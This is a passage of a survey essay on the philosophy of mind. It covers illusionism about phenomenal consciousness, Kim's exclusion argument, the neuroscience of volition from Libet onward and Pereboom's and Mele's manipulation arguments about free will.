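Dennett compared introspection to a computer's screen. A user can drag a file into a folder without knowing anything about the circuits, because the icons represent them in a simple and convenient way. He thought introspection likewise gives people a simplified view of what their brains are doing, which is useful as long as they do not take it literally. He added that there is no inner viewer watching a screen, and that the "illusion" consists in the beliefs and reactions that the simplified view produces.

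*Not Disillusioned* (Frankish, 2016) describes a more specific proposal by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. Graziano thinks the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it, which he calls an attention schema. The model leaves out neurons and signals, and represents attention as something like a mind taking hold of things. If a robot with such a model were asked about an apple in front of it, it would report that it had mental possession of the apple, and that this possession had no physical properties. Graziano prefers to call consciousness a caricature rather than an illusion, because attention is real and the model of it is useful.

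Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, sets out in more detail how people could come to believe in phenomenal properties. Suppose a woman looks at a ripe tomato. Her brain goes into a purely physical state, which Shabasson calls red*, and another process in her brain recognises the state and classifies it. As a result, she is inclined to say that she is having an experience with a red feel. His theory has three hypotheses about this judgement:

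- **Introspective opacity:** she cannot observe the process that classified her state. She has access only to its result.
- **The infallibility intuition:** she feels that the judgement could not be wrong. She might be mistaken about whether the tomato is red, but not about whether it seems red to her.
- **The justification constraint:** nobody can sincerely judge something while believing that they have no reason to think it true. So she believes, at least tacitly, that something justifies her judgement.

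She therefore believes she has a perfect justification but cannot find any observation or reasoning that provides it. Shabasson argues that people in her position unconsciously infer that their experience has a special quality they are directly acquainted with. Because she cannot break this supposed quality down or describe it, it also seems simple and ineffable.

Shabasson suggests that we feel infallible about how things seem to us because we have no way to check those judgements. The woman can look at the tomato again in better light and decide that it is orange, but she will not conclude that it never seemed red. He also suggests that a part of the brain closed off from general reasoning produces the feeling, so it would persist even if she became an illusionist.

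Shabasson acknowledges that parts of this are speculative. But the theory describes how people could come to believe in phenomenal properties without having them, which is what an illusionist needs. A realist will object that it explains only why the woman *judges* that her experience has a red feel, and that the feel itself still needs explaining.

### Can something seem to be an experience without being one?

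Someone can be wrong about whether there is beer in the fridge, but it is hard to see how they could be wrong about whether they feel thirsty. *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (Shabasson, 2024) quotes the philosopher Philip Goff's remark that "all there is to a feeling is how it feels". John Searle similarly argued that for consciousness, appearance is reality, so if it seems to someone exactly as if they are having a conscious experience, they are having one.

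This objection would refute illusionism if every illusion were an inner picture made of qualia, but Frankish defines illusion differently in the interview *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (Frankish and Sklutová, 2022). On his definition, someone is under the illusion of perceiving something when they undergo all the psychological effects that perceiving it would have, including the beliefs, emotions and memories. None of these effects needs to have phenomenal properties. The whole person undergoes the illusion, and there need be no smaller observer in their head.

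Chalmers agrees that this is coherent. Many people believe that they experience everything in front of them in full detail, although they see only a small part of it clearly. They don't need to experience the missing detail to believe this, only to judge wrongly that they do. Strong illusionists say that people make the same mistaken judgment about all experience.

Dennett also tried to show that realists have trouble saying what phenomenal properties are. In experiments on change blindness, people look at a picture that repeatedly changes colour in one place, with a brief blank between the versions, and often fail to notice. Dennett asked whether their phenomenal properties changed each time. If they did, people can be wrong about their own phenomenal properties. If they did not change until the person noticed, these properties seem to depend on what people judge, much as the facts in a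 story depend on its author. A realist can accept that people make mistakes about experiences they are not attending to, and still hold that Ted cannot be wrong about an intense thirst. So Dennett's dilemma weakens the claim that introspection is infallible, but it does not show that phenomenal properties do not exist.

### Is pain more certain than any argument?

Chalmers mainly objects that illusionism is false, not that it makes no sense. His argument resembles G. E. Moore's, who held up his hands to prove that there is an external world. Chalmers argues that people sometimes feel pain, that nobody would if strong illusionism were true, and that strong illusionism is therefore false.

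Frankish rejects the second premise because he thinks people do feel pain in the functional sense. Chalmers replies that when it seems obvious to us that we feel pain, we have the phenomenal sense in mind. He advises illusionists to deny outright that anyone feels pain, and to add that their theory predicts this denial will seem obviously false. Chalmers agrees that the theory predicts this, but his evidence against it is that people feel pain, not that this seems obvious to them.

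At this point both sides can only repeat themselves. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) argues that defenders of the argument cannot show that its crucial premise has the support they need. Frankish also tries to explain why the feeling of certainty proves so little. A causal process can always go wrong, so if people are certain of their experiences, they must be acquainted with them more directly. But a person must represent an experience to think or talk about it, and the representation might be wrong. Her thoughts about the experience would then lack any certainty that acquaintance gave her.

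Chalmers can answer that a belief about a present experience partly consists of that experience, so nothing has to pass from the experience to the belief. This would protect the belief but not explain how the certainty reaches the brain processes that produce her words. I may still be more confident that I have felt pain than that any premise of Frankish's is true. That is a reasonable ground for rejecting his conclusion, but it does not show where his arguments go wrong, and Chalmers himself thinks that neither side has a satisfactory answer to the charge of absurdity.

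### Why is this illusion so hard to believe in?

According to Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, most people find illusionism about consciousness absurd and almost impossible to consider seriously. This would be surprising if consciousness were just another illusion, since people readily accept that two lines are the same length even though they look different. In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer calls the problem of explaining this resistance the illusion meta-problem.

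His own solution, which Frankish summarises in his reply to commentators, is that people are born with a simple theory of how perception works. According to this theory, we learn about the world through experiences, which affect us in certain ways. An experience of a tomato is false if it affects us exactly as a true one would but no tomato is there. Now suppose Ted tries to imagine a false experience of pain:

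1. It would have to affect him exactly as a true experience of pain would.
2. Whenever he has a true experience of pain, he is in pain.
3. So being affected in that way involves being in pain.
4. So the false experience would involve pain, and could not be false.

If people think about experience in this way, the idea of an illusory pain will seem contradictory to them even if nobody has phenomenal properties. The contradiction comes from the innate theory, and illusionists can avoid it by defining "illusion" technically, as Frankish does.

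Kammerer's proposal is a good answer to the objection that illusionism must be false because it seems absurd. But as Frankish points out, it is not evidence that illusionism is true. Realists also have a shorter explanation, that the idea of an illusory pain seems contradictory because it is. The proposal would be more persuasive if psychologists found independent evidence that people are born with the theory it describes.

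### Is there a clear idea of what does not exist?

Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, also rejects phenomenal properties but doubts that anyone is under an illusion of having them. One reason is that philosophers explain "phenomenal" as "qualitative", "qualitative" as "what-it's-like", and so on in a circle. A realist can at least tell you to look inward and notice the properties, but an illusionist thinks there are none to notice, and so has trouble saying what people falsely believe they have found.

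Mandik's other reason is that an illusion has to affect people widely and predictably. When a conjuror makes a ball vanish from under a cup, nearly everyone watching seems to see something impossible. But people looking at a green field do not usually find seeing green magical. Mandik thinks only people who have studied philosophy tend to find it mysterious, and he would prefer everyone to stop using the word "qualia", whether to affirm or deny that qualia exist.

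Frankish replies that the idea is more common than this. People wonder where the colour of an after-image is, or whether others see the same red as they do, and children come up with some of these questions on their own. He grants that the illusion takes a little reflection to arise, but says the same is true of the errors in well-known probability puzzles that most people confidently get wrong. How widespread the impression is remains an empirical question, and Chalmers notes that psychologists have done surprisingly little work on it. The mixed answers in the 2025 survey of lay opinion suggest that the impression is common but far from universal.

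Balog raises a related difficulty. People who have never seen a unicorn can form the idea of one by combining the ideas of a horse and a horn. The idea of how pain feels does not seem to have parts, so it is hard to see how anyone could have acquired it if nothing ever felt that way. Frankish suspects that the idea does have parts. People with a condition called pain asymbolia recognise their pains but are not distressed by them, which suggests that recognising a pain and minding it are separate components of the ordinary idea. This is promising, but it does not yet explain how the idea could seem to have such vivid and specific content.

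Scientists learned about the physical world through experience, so Tartaglia thinks that if experience is an illusion, we should be less confident in physics and therefore in the physicalist case for illusionism. Frankish answers that only the phenomenal aspect of experience is illusory. Someone who sees a red postbox can be right about the postbox, because her visual system evolved to track the surfaces of objects, even if she is wrong about the nature of her experience. This reply seems sufficient unless reliable perception requires phenomenal properties, and an illusionist has no reason to accept that it does.

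### What the rival theories offer

Balog, a physicalist, thinks qualia are real and are physical states of the brain. She explains the apparent gap between qualia and brain states by the way we think about experiences. When someone attends to a pain and thinks about how it feels, the pain itself is part of the thought. The person grasps the pain directly without learning anything about neurons, whereas a neuroscientist's description of the same state contains no pain. So the two ideas will seem unrelated even if they refer to the same state. Water is different because chemistry can explain what we ordinarily know about it, such as that it is transparent and drinkable.

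This would answer the argument from strangeness, because experience would seem to resist physical explanation whether or not it was physical. Frankish objects that Balog explains why people *think* phenomenal properties are non-physical, but not how a felt quality could *be* physical. Her theory does leave this out, but she can reply that if the theory is right, we should not expect an explanation that makes the connection feel obvious. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* defends orthodox physicalism but calls it highly implausible that a gap between concepts causes the puzzlement.

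Dualists do not have to explain away anything that seems obvious to introspection, and they can suppose that basic laws connect experience to the brain. But they struggle to explain how experience could influence a physical world that already seems to have sufficient physical causes. Panpsychists try to solve this by placing consciousness in matter itself, so that it is present wherever there are physical causes. But they have to explain how countless tiny consciousnesses in particles could combine into Ted's thirst. Frankish adds that panpsychists preserve the influence of experience only by putting experience everywhere.

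Chalmers also uses the meta-problem to test scientific theories. Whatever a theory identifies as the basis of consciousness should help explain why people say they are conscious and find consciousness puzzling.

| Theory | What consciousness depends on | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | How far a system integrates information | A simulation with no integrated information could make all the same reports |
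| Global workspace theory | Information being available to many systems in the brain | This helps explain why people can report an experience, but not why it puzzles them |
| Higher-order thought theory | Thoughts about one's own mental states | Such thoughts do not obviously lead people to call those states conscious or puzzling |

None of these difficulties refutes a theory, but they matter more to realists than to illusionists, because a realist must show that experience itself is connected to the reports and the beliefs behind them. For an illusionist, explaining those reports and beliefs is most of the task.

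### How the two illusion claims differ

A philosopher's view of free will does not predict their view of consciousness. Galen Strawson denies that anyone is truly responsible for their actions, but is one of illusionism's fiercest critics and has said that there would be no suffering if it were true. Dennett defended the kind of free will he thought worth wanting, and rejected phenomenal properties. Derk Pereboom denies the free will that basic desert requires, and argues that introspection may well misrepresent what our experiences are like.

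Free-will sceptics have an easier task than illusionists about consciousness in one respect. They can say that Ted really experiences both the fridge and the sofa as open to him, and use that experience to explain his false belief about his control. Illusionists cannot appeal to phenomenal experience in this way, because they deny that there is any. Balog draws a similar contrast. She allows that science might dislodge ordinary beliefs about free will, but does not think any discovery forces us to give up qualia.

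In another respect, illusionists about consciousness ask people to give up less than skeptics about free will do. If Pereboom is right, judges should stop punishing people on the grounds that they deserve it, but a doctor who accepts Frankish's view still has every reason to relieve pain. Frankish compares illusionists to Hippocrates, who denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures. Strawson replies that illusionists have merely attached the word "consciousness" to something else, and Kant made much the same complaint about compatibilists and freedom.

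An illusionist can also accept a compatibilist account of free will, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which requires that people recognise reasons and act on them. This requirement concerns what a mind does, not how it feels.

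## Whether conscious decisions cause actions

Free-will sceptics and illusionists about consciousness need different arguments, but both positions would be stronger if conscious thought had no effect on what people do. If Ted's decision to get a beer played no part in his getting up, it would be hard to say that he controlled what he did. And if the way his thirst feels had no effect on what he says about it, the debunking argument for illusionism would be much harder to answer. A general argument about causes has led some philosophers to worry that conscious thought is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has causes but no effects. Others point to experiments, beginning in the early 1980s, in which brain activity started before people were aware of deciding to move.

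### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the general argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and later work. He aimed it at physicalists who think that mental states depend on brain states but are not identical to them. Many physicalists hold this view because two people can have the same intention even though their brains differ in detail. Applied to Ted, the argument runs as follows:

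1. The movement of Ted's legs has a sufficient physical cause, such as the firing of certain neurons.
2. Ted's intention to get a beer is not identical to any physical state of his brain.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else that happens at the same time as that cause also causes it, except in cases like that of two marksmen who each fire a fatal shot.
4. Ordinary actions are not like the marksmen's victim, with two independent causes each time.
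5. So Ted's intention does not cause his legs to move.

The argument does not depend on determinism. If some events in the brain happen by chance, we can restate step 1 as the claim that physical causes fix how likely Ted's legs are to move, and the intention still seems to have no further effect.

Kim rejected step 2 and held that intentions do have effects. He thought we could define an intention by its typical causes and effects, and then identify it with whatever brain state has those causes and effects. But he did not think anyone could define what thirst feels like in this way, so he accepted, with some regret, that the felt qualities of experience have no effects.

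### Causes that make a difference

Besides intentional agency and alternative possibilities, List requires of a free agent that its intentional states be the "difference-making causes" of its actions. He and Peter Menzies explained this idea in 2009 in a reply to Kim. They hold that one thing is a difference-making cause of another if two counterfactuals are true:

- If the first were present, the second would be present.
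- If the first were absent, the second would be absent.

To assess whether one thing causes another, we consider whether the second happens in the situations most like the actual one where the first is present, and then in those where it is absent. Suppose Ted's intention to get a beer consists, on this occasion, of an exact pattern of firing neurons, n1. Slightly different patterns, n2 and n3, would have amounted to the same intention and would also have made him get up.

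| Possible cause | If it were present, would Ted get up? | If it were absent, would he stay on the sofa? |
|---|---|---|
| The intention to get a beer | Yes, whether it consisted in n1, n2 or n3 | Yes |
| The exact pattern n1 | Yes | No, because n2 or n3 would probably have occurred, and he would have got up anyway |

The exact neural pattern, n1, is sufficient for Ted to get up, but it is too specific to make the difference. His intention does make the difference, so step 3 of Kim's argument is false if causes are difference-makers. But if Ted would have stayed on the sofa had his neurons fired in pattern n2, the intention would fail the first test and n1 would pass both. So which of the two makes the difference is partly an empirical question about how brains work.

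Kim thought instead that a cause must produce its effect, as a push produces motion, and difference-makers need not do this. A neighbour who forgets to water a plant makes a difference to whether it dies but does nothing to it. The two counterfactual tests also give the wrong answer when there is a backup. In Frankfurt's case, Jones would have shot Smith even if he had deliberated differently, because Black would have stepped in. Jones's deliberation therefore fails the second test, even though it causes the shooting. List and Menzies would have to ignore the backup, as Fischer and Ravizza do.

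A critic can also point out that a broader physical state, "n1 or n2 or n3", passes both tests. But if that state is Ted's intention, as Kim would probably say, then the intention causes his legs to move. If the intention is distinct from that state but depends on it, the intention still makes a difference. Either way, the exclusion argument does little to show that people lack control of their actions.

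The test is harder to apply to the way thirst feels. We would have to ask what Ted would have done if his thirst had not felt like anything. If the feeling is a brain state, or consists in what the thirst does, the answer is the same as for intentions. If it is something additional that natural laws connect to the brain, as many dualists think, the answer depends on what we hold fixed. If we removed the feeling but left every neuron as it was, Ted would still get up. If we kept the laws fixed, his brain would have to be different too, and he might stay on the sofa.

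The second option makes the counterfactuals true, but they could be true even if experience had no effects. In 1874 the biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness in animals to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it. If the whistle had been silent, the boiler might have been cold and the train might not have moved, yet the whistle does not pull the train. So difference-making shows that experience has a causal role only if we already have some reason to think experience is more than a by-product. Illusionists don't need experience to have a causal role, because on their view people's beliefs about their experiences produce all the effects attributed to the experiences themselves.

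### Libet's clock

Even if intentions cause actions, *conscious* decisions might not. Ted's brain might form the intention to get up and start to carry it out before he knows anything about it.

In the 1960s, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that negative voltage slowly builds up over the motor areas of the brain before voluntary movements. This signal, called the readiness potential, is too weak to see clearly in a single recording, so researchers average many recordings, lined up at the moment the person moves.

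Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983) compared the start of this build-up with the time people thought they had decided. Five participants watched a clock on which a spot of light went round every 2.56 seconds. They flexed a hand or wrist whenever they felt like it, usually 40 times in a series, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. When they had not planned the movement in advance, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before it, but they reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. Participants who timed a mild pulse to the skin on the same clock placed it about 50 milliseconds too early, so the urge may have come closer to 150 milliseconds before the movement.

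Libet concluded that the brain begins voluntary acts unconsciously, but he still believed in free will because he thought people could consciously cancel a movement in the short time before it began. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can stop once the readiness potential has begun. Participants tried to press a pedal while a light was green, and a computer turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. They could still cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it would have begun. The start of the readiness potential therefore does not commit a person to moving, although the experiment does not show whether the decision to stop also began unconsciously.

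The reported time of the urge is the weakest part of Libet's experiment. William Banks and Eve Isham found in 2009 that people placed their decision later if a beep sounded just after they moved, which suggests they partly infer afterwards when they decided. The review *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) concludes that Libet's method is inaccurate and may be misleading. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes his basic finding as apparently robust, but the 2021 meta-analysis it cites, by Moritz Braun and colleagues, found only six studies that measured the crucial gap between the start of brain activity and the reported intention, and its estimate was very uncertain.

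*The performance of mind* points out that Libet's participants had already consciously decided to move a finger before the readiness potential began, since they had agreed to take part and knew what to do. They only had to choose when. Philosophers of action distinguish this kind of general plan from the intention to act now, and Libet measured awareness only of the latter.

### Predicting decisions from the brain

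Two later experiments found signals that came earlier than Libet's or predicted individual decisions. The table compares all three experiments. Guessing would be right half the time for both predictions.

| Study | Participants | Recording | Activity before the reported decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libet and colleagues (1983) | 5 | Electrodes on the scalp | Readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds earlier |
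| Soon and colleagues (2008) | 14 | Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow | Choice of button predictable up to 10 seconds earlier, with about 60% accuracy |
| Fried and colleagues (2011) | 12 | Electrodes inside the brain | Decision to move predictable 700 milliseconds earlier, with over 80% accuracy |

Chun Siong Soon and colleagues showed participants a stream of letters that changed every half-second. Participants pressed a left or right button whenever they liked, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A computer program learned to predict which button they would press from patterns of activity in the front of the brain and in an area near the back. It could do this using scans taken about seven seconds before the reported decision. Because blood flow lags behind the activity of neurons, the researchers estimated that the activity itself occurred a few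 seconds earlier still.

The ten-second figure has attracted a lot of attention, but the predictions were wrong four times in ten. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program could predict a participant's choices about as accurately using only the buttons they had pressed on earlier trials. People are bad at choosing randomly, so some of the brain activity might have reflected their recent choices or a passing preference for one side rather than an unconscious decision.

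Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from 1,019 neurons in people with epilepsy while they did a version of Libet's task. Doctors had put electrodes in the patients' brains to locate their seizures. In the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, more and more neurons changed their firing rate over roughly the last 1.5 seconds before the reported decision. The researchers could make the predictions in the table from the activity of 256 of these neurons.

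These results are much stronger than Soon's, and they show that Libet's signal was not merely a quirk of recording through the skull. But the program only had to distinguish the run-up to a movement from an earlier period of rest. Every run-up ended in a movement, so the results do not show how often similar activity rises and falls without a movement following.

### Is the build-up a decision?

Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) argued that the readiness potential might mostly be noise. In their model, activity in the motor system drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. From one moment to the next, the activity *x* changes according to the equation

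*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + (*I* − *kx*(*t*))Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The leak *kx* pulls the activity back down, and *c* scales the random noise ξ. The push alone is too weak to reach the threshold, so the noise determines when the person moves.

Suppose we average recordings of many of these movements, aligned at the moment the noise crosses the threshold. The noise must have been rising just before each crossing, so the average slopes gently upwards for a second or more, much like a readiness potential, even though nothing special happened when the slope began. If the model is right, the decision is the crossing itself, which happens shortly before the movement and close to when people say they decided.

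The researchers also interrupted participants with clicks at random times and asked them to move as soon as they heard one. Before the fastest responses, the voltage was already drifting toward a readiness potential. Participants could not have been preparing for a click they did not expect, so they seem to have responded quickly when their brain activity happened to be near the threshold.

Other researchers dispute the model, but aligning recordings to the moment of movement is a general problem. Schurger (2026) re-examined a report that breathing affects the readiness potential in *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase*. Breathing and brain activity both tend to follow a regular pattern just before people move, so the two appeared to be linked. The link disappeared when Schurger corrected for this, and the original analysis also found a link in simulated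 data that had none.

### Choices that matter

Neuroscientists usually study finger movements because they can measure them. Haggard (2019), in *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*, notes that the control of action is easier to study than the control of thoughts, since an action ends in a physical event. But a finger movement at an arbitrary moment is an odd example of free choice. *Action fluency and conscious intention* describes a definition of volition as a cluster of features: the agent is conscious of the action, and the action is spontaneous or innovative, has no immediate trigger outside the agent, and serves a goal or responds to reasons. Most experiments examine only one of these features. Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so his experiment reveals little about acting for goals or reasons, the feature that matters most to compatibilists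 such as Fischer. Using several measures together, as in *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), is a sensible response.

Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences. Their 18 participants saw pairs of charities and pressed a left or right button to choose one. Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too* explains that when the choice mattered, the chosen charity stood to receive $1,000 and the other nothing, and when it was arbitrary, both would receive $500 whichever button the participant pressed. The researchers found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but did not find one before the choices that mattered.

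This fits Schurger's model, because people who have a reason to choose one charity do not need noise to decide. It also suggests that we should not draw conclusions about decisions such as marriage and careers from experiments on finger movements. According to Scientific American, Maoz and others later asked more than 600 people, who tended to rate arbitrary and meaningful choices as equally free. But the charity experiment was small, and a missing signal in one kind of recording does not mean that no unconscious activity led up to the choice. Earlier experiments that Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) cite in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* found larger readiness potentials before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones, which is hard to reconcile with Maoz's result.

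Fong and colleagues looked for signs of the decision itself by asking 49 people to collect balloons for an imaginary party. On voluntary trials, a balloon had two colours and participants chose one. On forced trials, it had only one colour. On both, they pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, and only later indicated the colour. This separated deciding from choosing which hand to move.

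A signal over the back of the head rose steadily before people pressed a key. It rose more steeply when they decided quickly, but reached about the same level just before the keypress however long they took. We would expect this pattern if the brain gathers support for an option until it has enough. The signal looked much the same whether people chose freely or had no choice. The readiness potential over the left side of the brain instead began at a fairly fixed time before the keypress and did not clearly follow the speed of the decision, so it may reflect a late stage of preparing the hand to move.

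If so, researchers who want to know when a decision forms have often been looking at the wrong signal. However, Fong and colleagues inferred that support was gathering from the shape of the signals, without fitting a mathematical model of the process. Choosing between pink and green for a hypothetical party also matters little more than moving a finger.

These experiments show that the brain often starts preparing an arbitrary movement before the person reports an urge to make it, but they do not show that it has decided by then. Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that the earlier activity is part of forming an intention. They add that an intention is itself a brain process, so it cannot lag behind the activity that constitutes it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accepts this but notes that *awareness* of an intention is probably a separate process and may well come slightly later.

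### Feeling like the author

Daniel Wegner's case against conscious will does not depend on timing. He and Thalia Wheatley (1999) had 51 students each move a cursor over pictures of small objects, using a board attached to a computer mouse. Each student shared the board with another person, who appeared to be a fellow student but worked for the researchers. About every 30 seconds the pair stopped on an object, and each rated how much they had intended the stop.

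The participant also heard words through headphones. On some trials the researchers' assistant forced the cursor to stop on, for example, a picture of a swan, and the participant heard "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they had heard the word 1 or 5 seconds before it. Wegner concluded that we feel we have willed an action if a thought about it comes shortly beforehand, the thought matches what happens, and the action has no other obvious cause.

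This is good evidence that people partly infer their own authorship, but the situation was unusual because two people were moving one board, which made it unclear who was responsible for any given stop. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that in Wegner's pointing experiments, participants' average sense of authorship over movements they had not made never passed the midpoint of the scale. Hearing "swan" also differs from deciding to stop on a swan. The experiment shows that people can feel they caused something when they did not, but it doesn't show what happens when they form an intention and carry it out.

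To test whether conscious decisions cause actions, researchers can get some people to form an intention and see whether they behave differently from people who don't. Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues have often done this by asking participants to decide in advance when and where they will do something, such as exercise or take a pill. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that people who made such plans were considerably more likely to achieve their goals, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. The philosopher Alfred Mele cites this work as evidence that conscious intentions affect behaviour.

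A sceptic would probably answer that the plan might have worked just as well if it had been unconscious. The experiments cannot rule this out, because nobody knows how to give people the same detailed plan without their being aware of it. But they do show that the decisions people consciously make and report affect what they do.

### Does consciousness have to come first?

Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, rejects the assumption that conscious thought must trigger each movement. On his theory, the build-up before a movement loads a motor programme without starting it, and a separate signal releases the movement within 20 to 50 milliseconds. Brain scans are too slow to detect such a brief event, and averaging many recordings blurs it. Afterwards, consciousness reviews what the person did and why, which influences what they do next time. Verschure thinks the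 delay is necessary because nobody can check an action against a standard while carrying it out. His companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), treats deliberation as rehearsing possible actions before releasing any of them.

On this view, Ted might get up for a beer before he is aware of deciding to, regret it on Sunday morning, and drink less the following Saturday as a result. Much self-control seems to work this way. The mechanism is still a hypothesis, though, and Verschure goes too far when he calls the timing of the readiness potential irrelevant. If people always became aware of important choices only after settling them, we would at least need evidence that the later review changed something.

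Neil Levy suggests another role for consciousness: bringing together information from different parts of the mind so that a decision can reflect all of a person's values. If the person had been conscious of the relevant considerations beforehand, a delay in becoming aware of the decision would not matter much. Kane's businesswoman needs to be aware of the assault and of her meeting, but perhaps not of the exact moment she makes up her mind.

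Levy's suggestion also implies a more serious threat than Libet's result. If people's actions regularly came from influences they did not know about and would reject if they did, their actions would not reflect their reasons. Some psychologists have thought that implicit biases work like this. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, different measures of these biases agree only modestly and predict behaviour poorly, and people have reasonable insight into their own biases. The evidence that people reason in self-serving ways is stronger, although some of it may show only that they started with different beliefs.

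### Why none of these experiments tests determinism

Determinism concerns the complete state of the world. Soon and Fried measured a tiny part of that state and found statistical links to what people did next. A prediction that is right 60% or 80% of the time may be imperfect because the researchers lacked information or because some of what happened was undetermined, and the experiments cannot show which.

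Even perfect prediction of movements from brain activity would not show that the brain is deterministic. If the neurons Fried recorded always predicted that a patient was about to move, this would suggest that the movement was fixed 700 milliseconds beforehand, but the neurons' activity might itself have been undetermined. Schurger's model contains a random term, but this does not support libertarian accounts of free will. The term stands for fluctuations that the researchers cannot track, and a computer can run the model with numbers from a deterministic program.

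Determinism does not depend on Libet's results. If he had found the opposite, with people reporting their decisions a full second before any change in the brain, determinists could still have said that earlier events determined both the decision and the brain activity. Finding a cause half a second before a movement also adds nothing to the Consequence Argument or to Strawson's. Libet himself did not take his results to support determinism, and in 1999 he wrote that undetermined free will was at least as good a scientific option as its denial.

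## Whether being shaped from outside stops a choice from being one's own

Even if people's decisions cause their actions, someone else might have caused the decisions. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly made Ted thirsty and inclined to act on his thirst. His intention to get a beer would still cause him to get up, but it would hardly seem his own. Incompatibilists use stories like this against compatibilists such as Frankfurt and Fischer, who think freedom depends on an agent's inner structure. A manipulator could produce that structure, and if determinism is true, causes outside our control produced it in all of us.

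### Professor Plum and the goddess Diana

Derk Pereboom's version of the argument has four cases, and in each of them Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks about his situation. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to weigh reasons in a way that is often egoistic. They cannot control him afterwards, but their programming leads him to kill White.
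3. Plum's community trained him from childhood to reason in this way.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world and came to reason in the same way.

Mickelson (2017), in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, lists the compatibilist conditions that Plum is supposed to meet in Case 1 of Pereboom's four-case argument. Plum acts in character, no irresistible desire drives him, he wants to be moved by the desire that does move him, he responds to reasons, and he can understand moral reasons and act on them. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is still not responsible in this case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so he is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that, in all four cases, Plum's decision was produced by a deterministic process that began with causes beyond his control.

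In Alfred Mele's version, the goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its complete state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she works out which arrangement of atoms will bring it about and assembles them into a zygote in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, a healthy, well-informed man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later, after deliberating rationally, he does what Diana planned. Suppose the planned act is keeping a wallet he finds in the street. Bernie is just like Ernie and also keeps a wallet, but his parents conceived him in the ordinary way.

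Mele's argument, like many others about manipulation, has the form that De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out:

1. The manipulated agent is neither free nor responsible for what he does.
2. No difference between him and an ordinary agent in a deterministic world is relevant to freedom or responsibility.
3. So ordinary agents in deterministic worlds are neither free nor responsible for what they do.

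Pereboom makes claims like the first two, but he argues from what best explains Plum's lack of responsibility. Determinism might not be the right explanation. Mele changes Case 2 so that every few seconds there is a tiny chance that the programming will incapacitate Plum, though it never does. The killing is then no longer determined, but Plum seems no more responsible for it. Mickelson and some other philosophers suspect that the real problem is luck in the traits that make us who we are, which is what Strawson's Basic Argument is about. If so, the argument would threaten libertarians as much as compatibilists.

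### Accepting that Plum may be free

Michael McKenna rejects the first premise in what he calls a hard-line reply. He suggests taking Pereboom's cases in reverse order. Someone with an open mind about compatibilism has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in Case 4, where he is an ordinary man. If no difference between the cases matters, this person should also keep an open mind about Case 1.

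If the cases do not differ, we could still reason either from Case 1 to Case 4 or from Case 4 to Case 1. Pereboom needs our judgement about Case 1 to be more trustworthy than our uncertainty about Case 4, and many people do feel surer about Case 1. McKenna answers that we learned to use ideas like freedom in ordinary life, so our judgements become less reliable as cases become stranger. He also points out that the values of some new parents and religious converts change radically in ways they did not foresee or control. We don't usually conclude that they are no longer responsible for what they do.

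Other philosophers try to explain why Ernie seems not to be responsible even if he is. Fischer thinks we notice that Ernie lacks autonomy, which in his view responsibility does not require. We might also be so ready to blame Diana that we overlook Ernie's share of the blame. Mele answers the second suggestion by supposing that Diana is insane and so not to blame either.

Patrick Todd has made the hard line more difficult to defend by arguing that incompatibilists need only the weaker premise that Ernie is *less* to blame than he would otherwise be. If Ernie doesn't differ from Bernie in any relevant way, determinism makes everyone less to blame. Some compatibilists accept this conclusion and say that people in a deterministic world could still be responsible to some degree. Their position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that determinism leaves ordinary blame unchanged.

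### Finding the source of an action

Philosophers who give soft-line replies accept that the manipulated agent is not responsible, or not fully responsible, but reject the second premise. McKenna doubts that these replies can succeed for long, because an opponent can rewrite the story so that the victim meets any condition a compatibilist proposes. In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a difference that they thought would be much harder to remove.

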